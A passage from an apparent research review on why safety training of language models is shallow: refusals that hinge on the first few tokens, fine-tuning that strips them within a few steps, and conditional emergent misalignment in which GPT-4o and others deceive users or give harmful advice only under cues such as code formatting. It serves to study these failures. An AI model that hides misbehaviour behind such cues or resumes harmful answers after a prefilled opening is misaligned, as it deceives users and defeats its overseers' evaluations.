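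We can also calculate how training would change each model. If a model can assign any probabilities, the objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the base probability of every complete response by e^(−λ·Harm) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With λ = 1, this gives the following changes.

| | I₁ | I₂ | KL divergence at token 1 | KL divergence at token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token settles harm | 0.21 | 0 | 0.074 | 0 |
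| Both tokens matter | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 0.072 |

In the first model, the probability of the harmful opening falls from 0.3 to 0.14, and the probabilities of the second token don't change. Raising λ to 6 would lower the probability of the harmful opening to about 0.001 but still wouldn't change the second token's probabilities, so anyone who supplied the harmful opening would get exactly what the base model would have written next.

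In the second model, by contrast, the probability of the worse first token falls from 0.5 to 0.36, and the probability that a harmful second token follows it falls from 0.8 to 0.60. Some of the protection therefore remains even when the worse first token is supplied. The ratio of the two changes is 0.54, close to the ratio of 0.56 between the two amounts of harm information.

### The KL term as a price on side effects

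The KL term penalizes every departure from the base model's predictions, whatever the reason for it. On a harmless request no response is harmful, so the first term of the objective is always zero, and the objective is lowest when the predictions stay unchanged. A perfect solution to this objective therefore has no side effects on harmless requests, whether the cause of the harmful answers was narrow or spread throughout the model. Side effects appear in practice because the model uses the same weights for harmful and harmless requests, or because the scorer misclassifies harmless answers as harmful.

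So a developer who trains with such a penalty and then finds other behaviour unchanged has mostly learned that the penalty worked. The same is true of DPO, which uses a frozen copy of the original model as a similar restraint.

The penalty also affects the prior probabilities in the Bayesian example, which treated removing a broad cause and merely blocking it as equally likely. Removing something that many behaviours depend on changes more of the output than blocking it at one point, so removal incurs a larger penalty. If blocking becomes three times as likely as removal and the example's other numbers stay the same, the priors are 1/3 for a narrow cause removed, 1/6 for a broad cause removed and 1/2 for a broad cause blocked. A clean result then raises the probability of "narrow and gone" from 0.33 to only 0.38, compared with 0.45 before, and raises "broad but blocked" to 0.57.

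### How much do the theorems assume?

Young's paper is pure theory and reports no experiments, so its force depends on whether its assumptions hold for real models.

The λ²·I_t result holds only when the harm weight λ is small, and in real refusal training it isn't. In the first two-token model, the leading term of the formula (half of λ²·I₁) gives a divergence of 0.105 at λ = 1, where the true value is 0.074. At λ = 5 it gives 2.6, and the true value is 0.34. Under the exact solution, cutting a harmful-response rate from base Llama-2's 68.6% to 0.5% takes a λ of about 6, so the formula can't be used to estimate the size of the change in a model like Llama-2-7B-Chat. The zero result still holds, because the second token in the example doesn't change at any λ.

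Young's main argument also gives each position its own parameters. Real language models use the same weights at every position, so a change aimed at the first token will affect later ones too. An appendix covers this case, in which divergence beyond the harm horizon can be above zero. Young calls that divergence incidental, because a change there can't be correlated with harm that earlier tokens have already fixed. This implies that late in a harmful answer, the aligned model's predictions should differ from the base model's, but it should be no more likely than the base model to switch back to refusing. The paper doesn't test this prediction.

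The most important assumption is that an early prefix determines whether a response is harmful. This holds fairly well for refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that base Llama-2 gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time on its own and 2.1% of the time after a five-word refusal opening. The variance in whether a response is harmful is therefore about 0.215 without the opening and 0.021 with it, a reduction of about nine-tenths. Ma and colleagues had models write down a decision before replying, and report that forcing the decision to refuse led to a safe reply in every case, even in models they had not yet trained.

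The assumption looks much weaker for harmful answers. With 40 tokens of a harmful answer already written, Llama-2-7B-Chat finished harmfully 57% of the time. That is a variance of 0.245, almost the largest possible, so the outcome still depended almost entirely on the later tokens. Some of this spread may come from the grading, which counted only the most harmful responses. If the first few tokens fixed the harm, as the harm horizon literally implies, deeper training would be pointless, because a model that stopped halfway through a dangerous answer would have done as much damage as one that finished it.

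The argument still works because I_t is an average over responses that the model itself writes, and a trained model hardly ever writes the harmful opening. In the second two-token model, the worse first token contributes 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 to I₂. If training reduces that token's probability to 0.01, the contribution drops to 0.0016, even though everything after the token is as undecided as before. As the fix gets better at preventing the harmful opening, training has fewer chances to correct what follows. This result is weaker than Young's theorem because the signal fades without vanishing, but it needs no harm horizon and leads to much the same conclusion.

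Young also treats the harm score as fixed and known. In practice, the score comes from a reward model, which Young notes may have its own harm horizon, learned from its training data.

### Preference data favour the opening

There is some evidence for that. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on shortened responses from standard preference datasets. (The first author, Xuan Qi, is not the Qi who measured shallow safety alignment.) On one dataset, a reward model trained on full responses picked the better of two answers 75.85% of the time on a standard test. A model trained on only the first 40% of each response scored 76.35%, and one trained on the first quarter scored 69.92%. On the safety questions alone, training on the first quarter did nearly as well as training on full responses (80.3% against 82.2%), but on ordinary chat the score fell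 from 80.7% to 59.8%. With two other datasets, training on the first quarter lowered safety accuracy by six or seven points.

The same thing happened when the researchers applied DPO directly to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its win rate against a reference model, corrected for length, was 21.45% before training, 24.90% after training on full responses and 24.85% after training on the first 40%. Training on only the first quarter produced no gain (21.13%). The pattern also held for answers written by people, so it isn't limited to machine-written text.

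"Early" here means the first half of a response, which may be a hundred tokens or more, far beyond the first five. The experiments show only that the first half is enough to learn the preference, so a reward model trained on the whole text may still use the rest. The researchers say they have no theory of why the signal appears where it does.

### Later tokens that teach little

Lyu and colleagues start by noting that a base model can already continue a refusal once someone has begun it. When the model is then trained to imitate complete refusals, it already predicts most of the later words, so there is little left to correct.

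In supervised fine-tuning, the correction to a token's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave that token. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and a later word 0.99, the corrections are 0.95 and 0.01. Tokens the model already predicts well also get small corrections in the rejected answer of a DPO pair. The base model predicts the later part of a harmful answer well, so training does little to make it less likely to continue one.

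Lyu and colleagues prove a formal version of this. If the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε at every position after some point, the training signal from those later positions is at most a constant times √(2ε). The result holds for one training step, and also for many if their total size is small enough.

Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the next token on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the factor √(2ε) equals 1, a limit that any set of probabilities meets, so the theorem rules out nothing at the measured values. By the simpler measure, a token with a probability of 0.5 still produces half the largest possible correction. They call the measured result a soft version of the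 assumption, and argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do equally well. That seems fair, but it explains why the signal at later tokens is weaker, not why it would be missing. The theorem also assumes that the early tokens change and covers only the later ones.

This account is compatible with Young's because they cover different kinds of training. Both describe training that provides no signal for later tokens. In one, training rewards whole responses, and later tokens no longer affect the score. In the other, training imitates examples, and the model already predicted the later tokens correctly.

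### Does the signal simply decay?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) attribute the shallow fix to the length of the response. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, the published version of the paper that counted the tokens a base model still favours, they argue that the training signal weakens from one position to the next. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes their signal as it passes through the network. Early tokens also affect every later prediction, so they receive signal from more terms of the loss than later tokens do.

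Most of the evidence is about the finished model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence between aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at the first positions to about 0.5 at the later ones. A decaying signal would produce this curve, but Young would expect a similar one, as would Lyu and colleagues. The 0.5 also agrees with the first half of Young's untested prediction, that late divergence stays above zero. The preprint *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* gives a formula for the size of the gradient at each position, and measuring that size during safety training would be the direct test.

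Both reasons would apply equally to a model's first training on ordinary text, which uses the same token-by-token loss. Yet after that training, base models predict later tokens better than early ones, as measurements by Lyu and colleagues show. Decay may weaken the signal from later tokens, but something specific to safety training must explain why so little of it remains.

Comparisons between training methods support the same conclusion. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) compared models trained with DPO, NPO (a variant of DPO that only lowers the probability of bad responses) and supervised fine-tuning on augmented data. DPO and NPO mainly changed the first few tokens, while supervised fine-tuning moved the model further from the base model and more evenly across token positions. Response length affects all these methods alike, so it can't explain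 the difference, but the choice of objective and data can.

The models of Ma and colleagues are the closest thing to a test of Young's idea. In one version of their method, the reward depended only on the written decision to comply or refuse and on a check that some reply followed, so harm, as the reward defined it, was determined once the model wrote its decision. This fits the peak in divergence near the decision, which a simple decay from the first token would not predict. However, some of the protection lasted beyond the decision.

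*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) is evidence against the strongest form of Young's claim, that shallow alignment follows "regardless of optimization quality". The paper compared ordinary training with a staged curriculum, which changes which examples a model trains on at each stage. It measured how much lower the log probability of each token in an unsafe response was in the aligned model than in the base model. Between positions 20 and 100, the average drop was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with the curriculum. If the logarithms are natural, those drops make each token about 27 times and 8,000 times less probable, respectively. Ordinary training therefore did affect the later tokens, but the curriculum affected them more. These figures are averages across models, and they don't show whether a refusal replaced the unsafe response.

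### Does a deeper fix have to cost more?

Young expects a trade-off because training that reaches later positions has to move the model further from its base, which may make it lose some fluency or knowledge. If so, developers who want few side effects would have a reason to prefer shallow fixes.

But the KL term averages over what the trained model writes, and that model rarely writes a harmful opening. Changing what it does after one should therefore add very little to the KL term. The models in *SAVeR²* fit this, with high divergence on safety data and low divergence on general data. So does an experiment by Bach and colleagues, who penalised the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned one while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was producing text. This held its divergence from the base model between 10 and 6 throughout a response to a harmful request. When responses began with four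 tokens of a harmful answer, the method reduced the harmful-response rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. Eight of nine general benchmarks moved by 1.2 points or less, and the ninth, ToxiGen, which concerns toxic language, dropped from 53.3 to 48.6. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

If depth is cheap, its price can't be what keeps training shallow, and the missing signal is the better explanation.

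### Is depth in tokens the right measure?

All these accounts measure depth by position in the response, and several researchers doubt that this is the right measure. Lyu and colleagues think the basic fault is that a model tends to continue whatever course its text has taken, at any point in the response, and they write that depth "is not the full primitive". Training that makes refusals hold for another 50 tokens does not change that tendency. Lyu and colleagues would consider a model safe if it could abandon a harmful course at any point.

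Young also concedes that harm depends on a response's meaning rather than its exact tokens. A model might settle on a harmful answer early that could still be worded in many ways, so a horizon measured in tokens need not match the point at which the meaning is settled.

Counting response tokens also can't detect what happens inside a model before it starts responding. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) examined the internal states of chat models at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, the states grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last of the formatting markers between the request and the response, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. The two groupings didn't always agree. When the researchers left out those markers, Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's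 from 96.0% to 58.9%.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar split further into the response. As the response grew longer, harmful and harmless conversations separated more cleanly at the inserted marker for the model's turn, where the classifier did well, but they remained hard to tell apart at the last token the model had written.

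## Why does a little more training undo the fix, and what does that prove?

Many developers train a finished model further, for example to summarise messages or write database queries, and the extra training can weaken its refusals. Very little training is needed if the new examples are harmful. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and tested it on HEx-PHI during training. Its harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps (adjustments of the weights), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

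The safety training may well have been shallow, but such a quick reversal doesn't prove it, because a model can also quickly relearn something that training really removed. The speed has to be compared with how fast a model that never had the behaviour would learn it.

### Where the further training acts

Qi and colleagues measured the effect of the harmful examples one token position at a time. An aligned model gives the first few tokens of a harmful answer a very low probability, so these tokens had the highest loss and produced the largest updates to the weights. After a few training steps, the model's predictions differed most from the aligned model's at those positions. The further training undid the change that safety training had made to the model's predictions for the first few tokens.

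Further training on harmless material also weakened the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat, but hardly affected those of the aligned Gemma-7B.

| Further training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summarising chats | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 81.6% |

The difference between the models may have little to do with the quality of their safety training. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma with a learning rate (the setting that scales each change to the weights) a quarter of Llama's.

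Step size mattered for Llama. In separate runs, its harmful-response rate reached 22.1% after only ten steps of training on summaries, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%. When it was trained on database queries, the rates were 13.6% and 14.9%. Qi and colleagues suggest this happened because Llama had learned in earlier training to open its replies to ordinary requests with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" The new examples go straight to the answer, so the first few steps make large corrections to the opening tokens. Those corrections may also disrupt the openings of refusals.

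Most of the damage from harmless data came from a few oversized steps at the start of training. When the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps (warm-up), the harmful-response rate fell from 23.4% to 3.8% after training on summaries and from 15.4% to 3.3% after training on database queries. The model learned both tasks as well as before. Warm-up made no difference with the 100 harmful examples (89.4%).

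### Holding the first tokens in place

If refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens, then keeping those tokens close to the original model's predictions should protect the refusals during further training. Qi and colleagues tested this with a modified training objective. It multiplies the usual correction at position *t* by a weight, which can be written as

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

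Here *r_t* is the probability that the model in training gives the token, divided by the probability that the original aligned model gave it. β_t sets the strength of the constraint. At the start the two models are identical, so *r_t* and the weight are both 1. If training raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, *r_t* is 4. With a β_t of 2, the weight then falls to 2/17, or about 0.12, and further training can hardly raise the probability. With a β_t of 0.1, the weight is still 0.93, and the constraint has almost no effect.

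The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. After training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama's harmful-response rate was 4.6% instead of 88.9%, and Gemma's was 1.9% instead of 81.6%. Llama still learned harmless tasks, scoring 50.1 on summarisation, against 51.7 with ordinary training, and 37.4% on mathematics, against 41.7%.

Where the constraint was applied mattered. With the weak setting at every position, the harmful-response rate was 86.2%. With the strong setting at every position, it was 0.5%, but the model learned almost no mathematics (2.1%).

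The constrained model's harmful-response rate of 4.6% also depended on warm-up; without it, the rate was 29.1%. The weight is 1 at the start whatever β is, so the first steps are the same as in ordinary training and can do much of their damage before the constraint has an effect. When the model was trained on the harmless summaries, the constraint barely helped without warm-up, and the rate was 23.1%. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that refusals depend on the first tokens when the training data are harmful, but with harmless data the protection came mainly from the warm-up.

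Holding the model's first five tokens in place preserves a shallow fix without deepening it. Training on the harmful answers can change the later tokens almost freely, so the model should still continue a harmful answer that someone else has begun.

Qi and colleagues also tested a model that they had trained to break off harmful answers partway through. When its response began with five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave harmful responses 2.8% of the time, against 42.1% for the original model. Its rate was 2.1% after harmless training on summaries, but 55.2% after training on the 100 harmful examples. That is lower than the original model's 88.9%, but a small amount of training still undid most of this model's refusals, even though they reached much further into its responses. How far a fix reaches into a response therefore only partly determines how well it survives further training.

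### A skill that training covered up

Nobody knows exactly what Meta's safety training changed inside Llama-2-7B-Chat, so explanations of its fragility are hard to check. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* by building small models whose abilities they had chosen.

Their main model has about 3 million weights and works on strings of the letters a, b and c. Each string comes with symbols that name a task, such as counting the a's. The researchers first trained the model on several tasks, including counting a's, and then fine-tuned it to count b's. They varied how much b-counting the initial training included.

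They also planted a shortcut in the fine-tuning data. In some or all of the strings, the number of b's was exactly one more than the number of a's, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. This method correctly gives eight for a string with seven a's and eight b's, but it also gives eight, instead of three, for a string with seven a's and three b's.

When the first round had included almost no practice with b's, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings where the shortcut worked, and its accuracy at counting a's collapsed. But the model was still counting a's. Fine-tuning had added a small change, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, that altered the result before it reached the output. An ordinary test would wrongly suggest that a new skill had replaced the old one.

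The researchers confirmed this by looking inside the model. When they deleted just 5 to 15 of the neurons that most hindered it from counting a's, its accuracy on a's recovered and its accuracy on b's fell. Deleting so few neurons could hardly create a counting mechanism, so the original one must have survived. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the number of a's from the model's internal activations. In most cases the probes did about as well as they did on the original model. The probes did worse when fine-tuning used the larger of two learning rates and the model had little earlier practice on b's, so in that case fine-tuning had damaged some of the old skill.

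The wrapper could also depend on how the task was named. In one experiment, three different symbols all meant "count", and fine-tuning used only one of them. Afterwards, the model failed to count a's when the prompt used that symbol but counted them perfectly with the other two, provided it had been trained enough on counting b's beforehand.

These models were learning a new task, whereas a safety fix tries to remove an old behaviour. Jain and colleagues therefore also trained models to answer wrongly whenever the task was to count a's. Probes could still recover the right answer from inside these models, and the skill came back about as quickly as before.

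### The model that never had the skill

To bring the skill back, Jain and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model on its original task again, a method called reverse fine-tuning. They used a lower learning rate than in the original fine-tuning, so that any recovery would have to come from small changes to the weights.

A quick recovery alone would prove little, because counting a's might be easy to learn. A control model that had learned to count b's but had never counted a's took 4,500 iterations (training steps) to reach perfect accuracy on a's, and only with the larger of the two learning rates. Models that had once counted a's recovered the skill in 100 to 1,000 iterations if they had been trained on both letters, and in about 3,000 if they had hardly been trained on b's.

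The gap in iterations is therefore smallest where the wrapper is clearest. The models that had relied on the shortcut needed two-thirds as many iterations as the control, a much weaker result than the 100 iterations at the other end of the range. But they recovered at a learning rate too low for the control to reach perfect accuracy, so iteration counts understate the difference.

Reverse fine-tuning can also show that a skill is gone. In another set of experiments, Jain and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that converts a short program directly into the weights of a language model, to build a model that counts a's, then fine-tuned it to count b's. After fine-tuning at a moderate learning rate, even very gentle reverse training brought the old skill back. After fine-tuning at a very large learning rate, the model counted b's correctly whether or not the shortcut was present, and reverse fine-tuning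 did not restore its ability to count a's because the larger steps had destroyed the old mechanism.

The researchers then repeated the test on models with 91 million weights that write children's stories. They tried three ways of removing the ability to write plot twists. The first was to fine-tune the model only on stories without twists. The second did the same but also added a request for a twist to the prompts of stories that had none, so that the model learned to ignore the request. The third changed the label on stories with foreshadowing to ask for a twist. They then retrained each model on stories with twists. The control had never seen a story with a twist in its first round of training. The table shows the share of stories that contained a twist for each of the two learning rates used to remove the ability.

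| Removal method | Before reverse training | After 30 iterations | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists left out | 44%, 69% | 81%, 88% | 81%, 75% | 82%, 94% |
| Left out, requests ignored | 12%, 12% | 56%, 44% | 69%, 81% | 75%, 81% |
| Left out, labels swapped | 31%, 50% | 88%, 81% | 50%, 62% | 75%, 81% |
| Control: never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After 30 iterations of reverse training, the six treated models wrote twists in 44% to 88% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control. But four of the six were already writing more twists than the control when the reverse training began, so part of their lead came from twists the fix hadn't removed. The other two, which had learned to ignore the request, started level with the control at 12% and reached 56% and 44%.

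That lead over the control is small. Every figure in the table except one, 82%, is a rounded multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the researchers judged about 16 stories per figure. If so, the difference between 44% and 31% is two stories.

Their loss measurements are better evidence. With reverse training, the treated models' loss on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 iterations to a level that the control never reached. After 3,000 iterations, the control had caught up in its share of stories with twists, so that share no longer distinguished the models. A comparison of this kind therefore has to look at early training.

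### When is a fast reversal evidence?

If a single weight in a model causes the target behaviour, and a few steps of training set that weight to zero, the fix is precise and the cause is gone. A few steps in the opposite direction would still restore the weight, and the behaviour with it, because a small change in training can undo another small change. The speed of the reversal therefore doesn't show whether a cause survived the fix.

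If the behaviour is easy to learn, a control model that never had it would learn it just as quickly as the fixed model. If the control takes hundreds of times longer, something in the fixed model must have helped it recover.

The Bayesian example from the first section shows this effect. Suppose a fix has given a clean result, but a tester sees the behaviour return within a few steps of further training. If the fix only blocked the cause, the probability of such a quick return would be 0.9. If the fix removed the cause, the probability would be 0.8 for a narrow cause and 0.2 for a broad one. These numbers are invented, as before.

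| Hypothesis | After the clean result | After a fast reversal | After a reversal much faster than the control's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow cause, removed | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Broad cause, removed | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Broad cause, only blocked | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.87 |

The fast reversal alone hardly changes the balance between a narrow cause that was removed and a broad one that was blocked. The last column covers the case where the tester also trained a control, and the fixed model relearned the behaviour much faster than the control learned it. This result has a probability of 0.8 if the cause was blocked and 0.1 if it was removed. A blocked broad cause is then about eight times as probable as a removed narrow one.

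The six-step reversal of Llama-2-7B-Chat has no such control, because Qi and colleagues did not have a Llama whose first training excluded harmful material, but there is indirect evidence. The base model complied with most of the requests, so the ability was there before the safety training. The requests also covered many kinds of misuse, and six steps on 100 examples could hardly have taught a model to answer them from nothing. The reversal is therefore good evidence that safety training left in place the knowledge needed for harmful answers. It is weaker evidence that the tendency to comply survived, because the harmful examples teach compliance directly, and a model that had lost the tendency might also relearn it in six steps.

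Training on the summaries is better evidence on this point, although its effect was much smaller. The summaries contain no harmful requests or answers, so they could not have taught the model to comply with harmful requests. Llama's harmful-response rate rose to 23.4% after that training, so the extra compliance must have come from something already in the model. A fix that wears off under unrelated training has left the underlying cause in place. However, warm-up removed most of this effect, so the loss of refusals also depends on how carefully someone trains the model.

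### Rival explanations of the fragility

According to the early-token account, refusals break easily because they depend on only the first few tokens of the response. Papers from 2026 offer other explanations, and under some of them a fix would be fragile even if it extended beyond those tokens.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, start from the way supervised fine-tuning works. Each step raises the probability of the text in the training data and lowers the probability of whatever the model currently predicts in its place. If a model currently refuses nearly every harmful request, then refusals are what gets lowered. Huang and colleagues call this the rebound force. In its simplest form, which ignores how training on one text affects predictions for another, it is

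$$F_{rebound} = -S\sum_i p_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_j q_j^2$$

*S* is the probability that the response is aligned. The *p_i* are the next-token probabilities among aligned responses, and the *q_j* are the next-token probabilities among all other responses. A negative result pushes the model away from alignment. The sum of squares is large when one token has nearly all the probability and small when many tokens share it.

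Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and always starts its refusals with the same token, while each of its other responses starts with one of ten equally likely tokens. The force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the refusals were also spread evenly over ten tokens, it would be −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. A model with one stock refusal should therefore lose it much more easily than a model that refuses in varied ways. By this account, Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals should be easy to remove because they have stock openings.

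The experiments fit this prediction. Huang and colleagues trained base models on four sets of safe responses, ranging from one fixed template to a wide mixture of styles, then trained them on either unsafe responses or ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. In both cases, models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster. Small training sets of harmless text can therefore undo a fix that relies on stock phrases, and more varied refusals should make the fix last longer.

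The same account applies when further training removes bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained models on bad examples of one narrow kind until the models misbehaved broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A few steps of training on good examples then removed most of the misbehaviour. So safety training isn't uniquely fragile, and if the quick loss of refusals proves that safety was superficial, then the misbehaviour was superficial too.

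Huang and colleagues can't measure the two forces in a model of this size, and they describe their experiments as consistent with the theory rather than as direct tests of it. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) examine why harmless fine-tuning can damage safety. Earlier work had found that safety depends on a small share of a model's weights. If only a thousand directions out of three billion mattered, a random change to the weights would have about one three-millionth of its squared length in those directions. Unrelated training should therefore almost never affect safety, but it often does.

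They answer that training may start in a direction that avoids the sensitive weights and then curve towards them. A toy example with two weights shows how. Let *x* be a weight that matters for the new task and *y* one that matters for safety, and let the loss on the new task be −*x* − *xy*. Both weights start at zero. At that point, changing *y* has no effect on the loss, so training moves only *x*. Once *x* is above zero, raising *y* also lowers the loss, so *y* starts to move. After a short training time *t*, *x* is about *t* and *y* is about *t*²/2. If the damage to safety grows with the square of *y*, it grows with the fourth power of *t*, so training for twice as long does about 16 times the damage.

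Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this for early training. Their result assumes that the sensitive directions are few and sharply curved, so a small movement along them does a lot of damage. It also assumes that training on the new task starts nearly at right angles to these directions, and that the curvature of the new task's loss bends the training path towards them.

Part of this was tested on two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. Training on any of seven datasets made the models more harmful. When training could change every weight, a score for how far the weights had moved along the sensitive directions mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions, picked because their effect on the weights resembled that of harmful data. The score did not work for LoRA, a very common method that uses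 fewer computing resources and trains a small add-on to the weights.

The score is calculated from the finished change in the weights, so it can show that damaging training ended up in the sensitive directions but not that curvature led it there. The researchers say that measuring the curvature term directly takes too much computation. The warm-up result from Qi and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the theory, at least as an explanation of what happened to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The theorem describes training in infinitely small steps. If gradual bending were the main cause, a gentler first ten steps in a run of more than 600 should only have delayed the damage a little. Instead, warm-up prevented most of it, which points to oversized steps as the main cause.

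*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of what is unsafe intact but damages the late layers, which determine whether that representation leads to a refusal. A common explanation of the damage is that a few of the training examples happen to pull against the weights that matter for refusals. The paper argues that such examples are enough to cause the damage but aren't necessary for it.

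The two geometric accounts seem to disagree about alignment, but they may not directly conflict because they make different comparisons. Springer and colleagues describe how unevenly curvature is spread within an aligned model, and they place alignment in the sharply curved directions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* compares a model before and after safety training, and finds that the training makes the relevant geometry flatter and more stable. It also finds that harmless training afterward makes the geometry sharper again in the late layers.

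If the routing account is right, the loss of refusals is shallow. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning tends to hide an ability rather than remove it, and there is no reason to think this applies only to abilities that developers dislike. A model that has lost its refusals may still have most of what safety training taught it, so a few steps of training on refusals should restore them faster than the original training produced them.

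Huang and colleagues trained base models on safe responses, then on unsafe ones until the safety score was back near its starting point, and then on safe responses again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models became safe in the third, although their scores at the start of that stage were about the same. Models that had learned to misbehave and then been corrected with good examples also relearned the misbehaviour quickly, and the longer the original training had lasted, the faster they relearned it. So a test score that has returned to normal doesn't show that the effects of the earlier training are gone.

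## Can a model pass the usual tests with the fault still inside it?

A fix that changes only the first few tokens of a response fails when somebody supplies those tokens. A fix that covers the whole response can still be shallow if it works only in some situations. For example, the model can behave well in ordinary conversation but misbehave when the prompt has a particular feature, such as a fragment of code. Testers who never include that feature will find nothing wrong.

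Researchers have mostly studied this through emergent misalignment. In the original 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. It then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers tested it with eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They asked each one many times and had another model judge the answers.

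On a similar test, the fault looks easy to repair. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code gave 0% misaligned answers after 30 more training steps on 120 examples of secure code. Training on good examples from unrelated subjects could also reverse the misalignment.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three such fixes. All three worked on the usual questions. But when the researchers altered the prompts to resemble the bad training examples, the models again gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users on subjects the training had not covered. The researchers call this conditional misalignment.

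### Mixing bad examples with good ones

A developer who suspects that some training examples are bad can dilute them with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with recipes. In their training sets, every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the total. They then wrote a second version of each of the eight questions, adding a mention of fish or the sea.

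GPT-4o trained on the 20% mixture gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner.

The 20% model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, the standard check for side effects, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Models with undiluted emergent misalignment had done worse on this test, so it can detect the fault when it isn't hidden. GPT-4.1, however, gave misaligned answers to several of the ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes, so a tester would have had some warning.

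The effect was larger when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Here the cue was an instruction to format every answer as Python code.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard questions, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Answers formatted as code, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Answers formatted as code, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

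Cutting insecure code from 90% of the training data to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misbehavior under the cue by only about a tenth, and GPT-4.1's by a little over a quarter. Models trained on data with just 5% insecure code still misbehaved under the cue. Other reminders of programming, such as a note that the user was a Python programmer, also raised the rate. The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice, where the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

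Sampling more conversations doesn't help much if the cue is rare. Suppose one conversation in a thousand contains it, and the model misbehaves in 22% of those. A tester who judged 800 random conversations would find no misaligned answers about 84% of the time. A service that handles a million conversations a day would produce about 220 misaligned answers daily.

### Why good examples can leave the cue in place

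Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad examples makes the model more likely to misbehave everywhere and also links misbehaviour to features of the examples, such as the presence of code. The fixes reduce the general tendency but may not remove the link.

A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Let the probability of a bad answer be

$$P(\text{bad}) = \sigma(a + c\,k)$$

where σ is the squeezing function from the DPO formula, and *k* is 1 if the prompt contains code and 0 if it doesn't. The number *a* is the general tendency to misbehave, and *c* is the extra tendency when code is present. Suppose the original model has *a* = −5 and *c* = 0, so it misbehaves 0.7% of the time with or without code.

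Every example of insecure code has *k* = 1, so training pushes *a* and *c* up by equal amounts. If training continues until the model gives bad answers to coding prompts 95% of the time, *a* + *c* has to rise from −5 to 3, so each rises by 4. Good chat examples have *k* = 0, so they can only change *a*.

| Training | *a* | *c* | Bad answers, no code | Bad answers, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
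| Insecure code | −1 | 4 | 27% | 95% |
| Insecure code mixed with good chat | −5 | 8 | 0.7% | 95% |
| Insecure code, then good chat | −5 | 4 | 0.7% | 27% |
| Insecure code, then secure code | −5 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

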